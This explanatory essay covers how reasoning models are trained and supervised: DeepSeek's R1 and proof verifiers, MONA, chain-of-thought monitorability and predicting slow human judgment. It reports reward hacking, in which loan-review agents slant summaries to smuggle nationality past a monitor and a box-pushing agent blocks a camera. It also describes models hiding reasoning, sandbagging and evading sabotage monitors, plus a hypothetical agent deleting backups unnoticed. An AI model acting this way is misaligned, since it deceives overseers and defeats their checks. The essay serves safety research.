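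DeepSeek published no figures with this account and warned that its failure does not show that the approach can't work. The worry about exploitation also applies to outcome reward models, and DeepSeek used neither these nor process reward models for reasoning tasks. So DeepSeek was partly choosing fixed rules over learned graders. R1's later training included a learned model of people's preferences for tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led R1 to exploit it.

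Long reasoning traces cause a further difficulty because they often revise or contradict their earlier parts, which makes a partial trace a poor guide to the result. Guo and colleagues give this as a reason for avoiding another kind of learned predictor. Step labels can also mislead for this reason. If a model makes a mistake, writes "wait" and corrects it, a labeller who stops at the first wrong step, as OpenAI's did, would mark good reasoning as a failure.

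Fixed rules only work where a program can recognise the right result. DeepSeek's mathematics questions all had a number, expression or equation as the answer, and the team left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Its 22,000 science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options. A blind guess on a question with four options earns full reward a quarter of the time, so lucky answers are probably much more common in science than in mathematics.

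### What the written examples added to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, first training it to imitate a few thousand examples. The team drew these from R1-Zero's own traces rather than from records of people solving problems, and kept readable ones with correct answers. People rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mostly to make a better product, since users like reasoning in the first person. Guo and colleagues warned that this style may also lead people to trust the model more than they should.

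After training on the examples, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on checked answers, with an added reward for staying in one language. It then did another round of imitation training on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that included human preferences.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the written examples | After the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
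| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

Guo and colleagues describe the 59.0% as a partial loss of reasoning ability, which they attribute to the small number of examples. It can also be seen as a large gain over the 15.6% that V3-Base scored before R1-Zero's training. A few thousand rewritten traces were therefore enough to pass on much of what R1-Zero had learned by trial and error.

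The final R1 follows instructions and writes code much better than R1-Zero. The two models score about the same on AIME, and R1 does worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. The examples made the reasoning readable, but there is no clear sign that they made R1 better at mathematics. In a separate test, the language reward slightly lowered performance. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the AIME result, since R1 solved 75% of the 2025 exam, which took place after its training.

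### Copying people or copying models

DeepSeek skipped imitation training for R1-Zero because the team suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Guo and colleagues argue that the solutions people write down often leave out reflection and checking. This is plausible, since a textbook solution doesn't show the writer's wrong turns or how the writer noticed them.

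The evidence on this point is weaker than the argument. The nearest comparison in DeepSeek's tables is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which is the same base model after conventional training. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME, about half of R1-Zero's 77.9%. But V3's training had many aims besides mathematics, so the gap can't be attributed to the human examples. A better test would first train one copy of a model to imitate human solutions, skip that step for another copy, and then put both through the same reinforcement learning. DeepMind's 2022 trial came close to this on a small scale, and the human solutions improved the reasoning steps more than the final answers. DeepSeek's scores all measure final answers, so human examples might still improve the steps without raising the scores.

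There is much stronger evidence that model-written traces are good material for imitation. DeepSeek trained smaller open models from other companies on the 800,000 samples from R1's development, using imitation alone. This is distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the output of a larger or slower one. The team also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on one of the base models, Qwen2.5-32B, so the two methods can be compared.

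| Test | Reinforcement learning on results | Imitation of R1's traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Imitation produced higher scores on every test, by a wide margin on AIME. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME after distillation, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length.

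But the small model imitated a far larger one that had learned by reinforcement learning on checked answers. The table shows that a small model does better by copying a strong reasoner than by exploring alone, but not that imitation could have produced the strong reasoner. Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and expect that going beyond human ability will still take larger models and more reinforcement learning.

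DeepSeek also states that distilled models consistently outperform models trained on human-written data, but gives no figures. A fair comparison would need the same questions for both, and probably traces of similar length, since R1's mathematics samples average about 6,000 tokens and few people write solutions that long. Distillation can also pass on bad reasoning. For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek kept only traces with correct answers, which removes most failures but keeps any trace that reached the right answer by luck.

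### When a total is as good as step scores

It is surprising that answer checking did this well, because step labels seem to carry much more information than a single verdict of right or wrong. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie offer a theoretical explanation. They assume that every step in an attempt has a true score and the outcome is the sum of those scores. They then compare a learner that is given each step's score with one that is given only the total. The second learner can look for a scoring rule whose sums best match the totals, much as a person could work out a shop's prices from enough receipts that list the items but show only the total. It can then use the estimated step scores as if they were real.

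The difficulty is that the new model being trained will behave differently from the one that produced the data. Suppose a walk has ten junctions, each with two paths that both lead to the next junction. The old model chooses at random and the new one always goes left. The new model takes each left path twice as often as the old model did, but the complete all-left route 1,024 times as often. Researchers had assumed that learning from totals requires data that cover whole routes well, which is close to impossible for long attempts. The theorem shows that the data only need to cover the individual steps, which step feedback requires anyway.

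More exactly, the error in estimating how well the new model will do is, with high probability, at most a constant times

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/*δ*) / *N*)

Here *H* is the number of steps, *C* is the largest ratio for a single step (2 in the example), |*R*| is the number of scoring rules considered, *δ* is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and *N* is the number of attempts in the data. To keep the bound the same when *H* grows tenfold, *N* has to grow about a thousandfold. The phrase "up to polynomial factors" covers increases like this. They are far smaller than the exponential growth that researchers had feared, but a developer who has to pay for data might still prefer step labels.

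The assumption that step scores add up to the outcome is strong. In Ana's journey, the answer gets full marks but a person grading the steps would not give them full marks, so no set of honest step grades adds up to the outcome. The theorem is about achieving high totals, so if the total only records whether the answer is right, the theorem has no bearing on whether the steps are sound. It also assumes that the list of scoring rules includes the true one and that the data is fixed, whereas R1-Zero kept producing new attempts as it learned.

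In the example, the ratio for a single step stays small because all routes meet again at the next junction. For a language model, though, the position is normally the whole text so far, and two different openings never become the same text. The ratio for the last step is then as large as the ratio for the complete attempt, 1,024 instead of 2. Learning from step scores has the same problem, so the theorem still implies that the two kinds of feedback are roughly equal, but it no longer guarantees that either will work with a reasonable amount of data.

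Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any advantage of step feedback in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms, not from information missing in answer labels. That may be true when the goal is right answers. Step labels beat answer labels on identical solutions in OpenAI's controlled experiment, but that result is compatible with their conclusion because the theorem allows a polynomial gap.

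They also examined step labels made from rollouts, and proved that rewarding a step by how much it changes the chance of success leads to the best model, whichever model writes the rollouts. Rewarding it by the chance of success itself may not lead to the best model. For example, if a solution is already likely to succeed, a step that adds nothing would earn a high reward based on the chance of success, but zero based on the change in that chance.

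### A checker for whole proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek returned to grading the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding final answers had brought models close to the maximum score in competitions such as AIME within a year. But models trained this way still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Many theorems also have no final answer to check.

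The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers then trained a verifier model to analyze each proof in writing, list any faults, and end with a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

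This had the same weakness as rewarding answers. A verifier could give a bad proof the right low score, justify it with a fault that didn't exist, and still receive full reward. So experts also graded some of the analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this judgment raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its proof scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so part of the rise may only reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

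The model that writes proofs learned from the verifier. It had to assess its own work after each proof, because the researchers had noticed that it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. The table shows the reward if the written assessment gets full marks for quality, although a false claim would usually lose some of those marks too.

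| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

This falls between outcome and process supervision. Each proof gets one score, as in outcome supervision, but the score depends on whether the reasoning holds up. It resembles the overall verdict in OpenAI's small experiment, which did better than the answer check but worse than step labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyzes in theory how much step labels help in training a verifier when the number of examples is fixed. Its running example is a compliance assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict in 12 steps of legal reasoning, each of which somebody would have to label. But the paper's verifier only has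 to determine whether a chain of steps reaches the right answer. By that standard it should accept Ana's journey, which a verifier for proofs should reject.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek combined the new model with a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best proofs to address the faults it found. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six, plus part of another, at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof.

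These are good results, and because people graded the arguments, they are direct evidence about reasoning, unlike R1's scores. Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but the judge was their own verifier, which they had trained the model to satisfy. The results also don't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of a newer base model and a great deal of computing power.

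As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and in the last two rounds of training DeepSeek replaced its human labellers with automated checks. The verifier analysed each proof many times, the meta-verifier checked the reported faults, and the proof received the lowest score that enough of the confirmed analyses supported. If no faults were confirmed, the proof was labelled correct. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if the verifier consistently misses some kind of error, proofs containing it will be labelled correct, and the next verifier will learn to accept them. Formal proof languages such as Lean avoid this problem because a program checks every inference, but they only help with arguments that somebody can translate into them. Another system, Seed-Prover, also solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems by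 writing formal proofs.

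## MONA and the choice of whether to grade visible reasoning

DeepSeek left R1's reasoning ungraded mostly for practical reasons, but the choice also affects safety. Ought had argued that supervising steps would keep systems from gaming the measures of their success. Whether this works depends on how training uses the step scores. When an agent takes several actions in a row, ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to increase the total reward over all of them. Training can therefore reinforce a bad early action that sets up a large reward later, even if somebody graded every action.

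Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", as a way to prevent reward hacks that take more than one step.

### The two objectives

Suppose a task has *T* steps and *r*(*i*) is the reward at step *i*. When ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step *i*, it tries to maximise the expected value of

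*r*(*i*) + *γ* *r*(*i* + 1) + *γ*² *r*(*i* + 2) + … + *γ*^(*T* − *i*) *r*(*T*)

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every later reward and maximises

*r*(*i*) + *A*(*i*)

*A*(*i*) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much this action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can tell why each step is useful.

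The team tested this on loan applications generated by a program. The agent first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. A second model monitored the summary and took away reward for any mention or hint of nationality. The decision earned +1 if it matched the recorded answer and −1 if it did not.

The researchers set the recorded answers so that Welsh applicants were always accepted and English applicants always rejected, while the applicant's income and expenses pointed to the recorded answer only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. To do better, it has to convey nationality without the monitor noticing, for example by describing English applicants more negatively. The table shows what each of the two objectives would give for writing each kind of summary, if the agent then makes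 the best decision it can and *γ* is 1.

| Summary | Monitor's penalty | Average reward for the decision | Ordinary objective | MONA's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Slanted by nationality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the slanted summary, and MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer it. In the experiment, the ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and the MONA agent roughly 0.4. Both kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The ordinary agent praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application listed her as Welsh, and warned of her "extremely low disposable income" when it listed her as English.

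Both agents had the same monitor and rewards, so grading the summary was not enough to prevent the hack. The difference was whether the reward for the decision also trained the summary.

### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA's approval can't be based on observed results. In another version of the loan test, the team had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent went back to slanting its summaries. The same restriction rules out the rollout labels used in mathematics, such as Math-Shepherd's, because they score a step by what happens after it.

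Approval is harder to supply when it must be based on predicted results instead of observed ones. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied another of the team's tests. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original project's data, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

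Heath then replaced the perfect approval with the predictions of trained models. The best version never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task probably hasn't learned to cheat at it either, so not hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

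Even when the overseer's approval is well judged, the agent can't discover good plans that the overseer does not foresee. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so MONA would have trained the program not to play it. Losing such moves is serious in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, and a similar loss would be serious in mathematics with checked answers. But when the measure of success is flawed, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people can't always tell which. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where developers can usually still notice and fix reward hacks.

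MONA is less restrictive than imitation because the agent can pick a better action than an expert would have chosen, as long as the expert's own estimates rate it higher. If the approval for each action is the total reward the expert would expect to collect by taking over from that point, a perfectly trained MONA agent provably does at least as well as the expert.

The overseer's approval during training could also come from a whole research project, so a model could in principle learn from much longer human thought than a rater's first impression. But letting a stronger predictor make the judgement can bring the problem back. Traders in a prediction market might spot the slant in a loan summary and predict a high reward because of it, without ever mentioning that it is a cheat.

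MONA has no effect on hacks that fit inside a single step. For example, a programming agent can write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. The developer has to keep steps small enough for an overseer to catch such hacks.

### The case for leaving reasoning ungraded

Many safety researchers think developers should avoid grading a model's chain of thought, even if overseers should approve each step the model takes. *MONA three month later*, the team's follow-up, notes that earlier research found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can lead it to hide undesired reasoning while keeping the undesired behaviour.

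Grading a model's visible reasoning could remove a useful source of warnings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. If graders punish such statements, the model may make fewer of them without cheating less.

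In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Other systems can still read the reasoning and raise an alarm, because an alarm need not affect the reward.

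Developers have found this rule hard to keep. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders had access to the chains of thought (CoT) during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Anthropic had made the same mistake with models including Mythos and Opus 4.6. OpenAI was less worried about these incidents after investigating them, and the Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Limited grading may therefore do little damage, but OpenAI still expects enough of it to make reasoning less informative, and nobody has established how much is enough.

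### Whether traces state what drove the answer

An ungraded trace is worth protecting only if it reveals something true about how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and treats validity separately. The solution about Ana's journey would be faithful if the model really did add a speed to a time, even though that step is wrong, while a perfect solution would be unfaithful if the model had settled on 12.5 before writing it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the information in the question affects the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when that information can bypass them.

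The evidence is mixed on whether models' visible reasoning is faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several results, including a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models often based their answers on a hint in the question without mentioning it. Emmons and colleagues found in the same year that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. These findings are compatible, since a model can use a hint without working anything out. They suggest that monitoring visible reasoning is more reliable for misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning.

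Models also keep writing after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model internally committed to an answer with when that answer appeared in its trace. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two points often differed, most commonly because the model kept "reasoning" after committing. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently, and the internal measure could miss beliefs stored in more complicated ways. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that when a trace influences the output, the model may not acknowledge it.

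Grading isn't the only cause of unfaithful traces. In one run of the loan experiment, the MONA team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent earned more reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and slanted the summaries. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it never tried the strategy that would have earned more reward. If they are right, a model can learn not to mention a motive in one part of its training and learn to act on it in another, even if no grader ever penalizes its reasoning.

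For a while, rewarding only results seemed to keep models from disguising their visible reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on tests in which models had to follow a rule while thinking, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10%. Reinforcement learning on checked answers cut this ability by more than a factor of ten. A model that can't control its reasoning on request should also have trouble disguising it.

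OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, makes this less reassuring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and stressed that these findings came largely from tests that told the model to evade. But Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability on the standard evaluations.

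OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in that reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

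OpenAI already aimed not to grade reasoning, so that policy was evidently not enough to keep monitorability from falling. Design changes could reduce it further. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written fragments. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried mainly about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning is completely opaque. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI was proposing that developers be required to meet monitorability criteria before their models pass a first capability limit.

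### Approving actions without grading thoughts

MONA can be used without grading the agent's visible reasoning. Suppose an agent has to cut a company's storage costs. It writes in its chain of thought that deleting the backups would save the most and that nobody will notice until one is needed, and then it proposes to delete them. Training on next month's bill would reward the deletion. A grader who reads the reasoning would penalise it, but might be more lenient if the remark about nobody noticing were missing, which would teach the agent to leave it out. An overseer who sees only the proposal can still reject it because deleting backups is a bad idea.

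MONA requires approval only of the action. A step in MONA ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a long chain of thought and the action that follows it can form a single step. Approving such a step is much coarser than the line-by-line grading behind process reward models. A developer could therefore have people approve actions without seeing the chain of thought, and have a separate monitor read it.

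This removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that looks good, but some indirect pressure remains. In training like R1-Zero's, all the text in an attempt shares one score, so approving an action also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. If a model can get a bad action approved by presenting it well, training will strengthen the reasoning that led to that presentation. The reversed loan experiment also suggests that habits from one kind of training can affect what a model writes in another.

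Developers also partly choose where to draw the line between thoughts and actions. The loan summary was the agent's visible reasoning about the applicant, but it was also an action because the next step depended on it. When the aim is sound reasoning, somebody has to judge the argument as well as the final answer.

One compromise is to let the model think in an ungraded draft and then submit a justification for people to grade. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer approves it, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely, presumably because a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad action. A monitor could compare the justification with the draft and look for reasons that appear in only one. This check would work only while the draft still shows what the model is doing.

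## Predicting what people conclude after longer thought

An overseer who approves an agent's actions would probably judge them better with five days to think about each one, but that is too slow for training. A model could learn to predict what the overseer would conclude after that long. Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, his slides for a 2017 workshop, and tested a simple version with Ought.

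Because slow judgments take so much of people's time, the project collected many quick ones and hoped they would help predict the slow ones. AlphaGo's developers trained a fast network to imitate a slow search through possible moves, which was an easier version of this problem because a computer can run many such searches. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the project as similar to the early stages of distillation.

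### The questions and the prediction task

For the main study, Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions were estimation problems that people had to answer without looking anything up. One was whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million. In 15 seconds, most people can only guess. With a few minutes, they can work out that $600 is 2,400 quarters, which weigh about a fifth of an ounce each, or about 30 pounds in total. Canada covers just under 4 million square miles, so the product is below 120 million and the answer is yes.

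Participants gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next 60, and then had another 180 to give a final answer. The other questions were claims by American politicians and journalists, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could search the web for these, and professional fact-checkers' verdicts served as the answer key.

The algorithms had to predict each person's slow answer. If *h*(*q*, *u*, 2) is the slow answer that person *u* gave to question *q*, and *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2) is the algorithm's prediction, the error is

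(1/|*T*|) × Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]²

where the sum runs over the set *T* of question-and-person pairs in the test. This is squared error again, but measured against the person's slow answer instead of the truth, so an algorithm can get a perfect score only by predicting people's mistakes along with everything else.

The researchers also hid most of the slow answers in the training data, to simulate a project that could collect only a few. In the most extreme version, 3% of the training pairs kept their slow answer and 90% kept only the fast one.

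| Prediction method | Estimation, all slow answers kept | Estimation, 3% kept | Political claims, all kept | Political claims, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
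| The true answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| People's average answer, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The best method was not very accurate. Its error of 0.098 corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%. The improvement was even smaller on political claims. With nearly all the slow answers hidden, matrix factorisation, a standard technique for recommending films, still achieved about two-thirds of the best method's improvement on the estimation questions. Quick answers therefore help to predict slow ones, at least when the slow ones take only four minutes.

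The last two rows are for imaginary algorithms that are given the true answers. Even on factual questions, predicting the truth with certainty did far worse than always guessing 50%, because people often hedge or are still wrong when their time runs out. Having the true answers helped only when the algorithm also had information on how people typically respond to true and false statements.

### Why the test failed

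Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, mainly because slow answers were too similar to fast ones. People who were confident after 15 seconds seldom changed their minds, and anyone could stop early, so some "slow" answers took only 30 seconds.

An earlier pilot with paid participants shows how much this depends on the questions and the time limits. Its four limits ranged from 5 to 320 seconds for estimation questions and from 20 to 540 seconds for political claims. Accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on estimation, though 5 seconds is barely enough to read some of the questions. On political claims, accuracy rose only from 56% to 65%, and even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

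On the political claims, squared error tended to get worse with more time because participants' confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Someone who always answers 50% has a squared error of 0.25, while someone who is 90% confident in each answer but right only 65% of the time averages 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81, or 0.29. Several minutes of searching the web could therefore make people right more often but make their probabilities less reliable. This counts against the hope that these short trends lead to considered judgement, though nine minutes is a very small part of the time that such judgement takes.

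The researchers' other complaint was that differences between people looked like noise. When they ranked participants by their scores on half of their answers and checked the ranking on the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. Half the participants had answered five questions or fewer on each task. Film recommendations work because people with similar tastes agree about many films, but the algorithms had no comparable pattern to use here. That is probably why the neural network, which was designed to learn something about each person, barely beat 50% on the estimation questions. The method that did best on those questions didn't take into account who was answering.

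The researchers explain in a footnote that, to keep the training and test data separate, they took each answer in the test and removed the same person's fast answer to that question from the training data 80% of the time. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the algorithms usually had to predict a person's slow answer without knowing their fast one. The results also don't include the simplest baseline, which is to assume that people will stick with their fast answers.

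### What a better test would need

Predicting what people conclude after longer thought is a useful test only if the extra time makes a large difference to their answers. If people are right 60% of the time after a minute and 62% after an hour, a model can predict the one-hour answers well by copying the one-minute answers. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that require more research than theirs did, and on which a little more work usually produces a slightly better answer, so that participants have a reason to keep going.

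A good test also needs several time limits, and the training data should exclude answers from the longest one. Even in the hardest version of the 2018 study, the algorithms saw some four-minute answers, so they never had to predict beyond the amount of thought in their training data. A better experiment might collect answers after one minute, ten minutes, an hour and ten hours, train a model on the shorter three, and ask it to predict the ten-hour answers. Success wouldn't prove that the method could predict what people conclude after a year of thought, but it would be much better evidence than predicting four-minute answers from other people's four-minute answers. The available evidence should stay the same throughout, since new information can also change people's answers. Human forecasters, for example, revise their probabilities over months partly because new events occur.

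Records of the steps would help because the same change of mind can have different causes. Suppose two people move from 50% to 80%, one after finding the original budget figures and the other on a hunch. A model trained only on their probabilities couldn't learn that more research is likely to change the second person's answer. A later set of slides on the project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, suggests recording people's explicit reasoning and their web searches. These records would also let researchers check whether a model trained on the steps predicts the results of long deliberation better than a model trained only on the answers people reached.

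Some questions should appear only in the test data. In the 2018 study, the same question could appear in both the training and test data, answered by different people, and the best method on estimation relied entirely on other people's answers to the same question. That method would have no data to use for questions nobody had answered, where predictions of human judgment would be most useful.

Finally, the researchers need an answer key, separate from the target, to tell whether a model has predicted people's deliberation or just found the correct answer. They can tell these apart only on questions that people still get wrong after ten hours of thought. If people give a true claim a 30% chance after ten hours, a model that also gives 30% has learned how they think about the question, including their mistakes, while a model that gives 95% has solved it. This matters more now than in 2018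 because current language models have already learned many of the facts that the volunteers had to estimate, such as the size of Canada. Researchers can't make this check for most of philosophy, because it has no answer key.

This would be expensive. The later slides give $100 as a guess for the cost of a two-hour expert judgment. At that rate, a thousand ten-hour judgments would cost $500,000, and most questions would need more than one person.

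### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used far more data, but of a different kind. They trained a model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and trained it on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The transcripts describe what participants saw and did, but Centaur was trained to imitate only their responses.

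Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than untuned Llama did, and better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one experiment. On average, it gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models (geometric means calculated from the reported log-likelihoods). It also did better than Llama when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option game, or used logic problems from a law school entrance test. The training data contained no logical reasoning experiments, so Centaur meets the requirement for new questions much better than the 2018 study did.

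Centaur does worse at accounting for thinking time. Participants made an average of 178 choices each, so most choices probably took seconds. People tend to respond more slowly when they are uncertain, and Binz and colleagues found that a statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's. But this doesn't show that Centaur can predict what someone would choose after another hour. In their own tests, the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's reaction times and short-term memory differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add in *Not Even Wrong* that there is no obvious mapping between Centaur's processing and human thinking time. Centaur has no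 setting that users can adjust to see what its simulated person would think later.

A more serious problem for predicting long deliberation is that Centaur usually had a person's earlier choices to work from. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a game in which one of two options is rewarded more often, until the odds reverse halfway through. Suppose a player picks A for 55 rounds and then B for 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is used to generate those 99 choices without seeing the player's, every one of them is A.

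When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. Untuned Llama was worse at predicting the next choice but adapted more normally. The comparison data for this game came from a simple mathematical model of learning rather than from people, which weakens the result a little. But Centaur also made many more errors than real participants on a card-sorting test that was new to it, both by sticking with a rule after it had changed and by abandoning a rule that still worked.

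Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, with better results. In a game about when to try unfamiliar options, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same game and found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more rounds left to use what it learned. The teams used different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement, because similar total scores can come from different patterns of choices.

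A model that predicts each line of a person's notes from the lines before it may do very well when the person wrote those earlier lines. To predict what the person would conclude after a month, the model has to write all the notes itself, and its early mistakes affect everything that follows.

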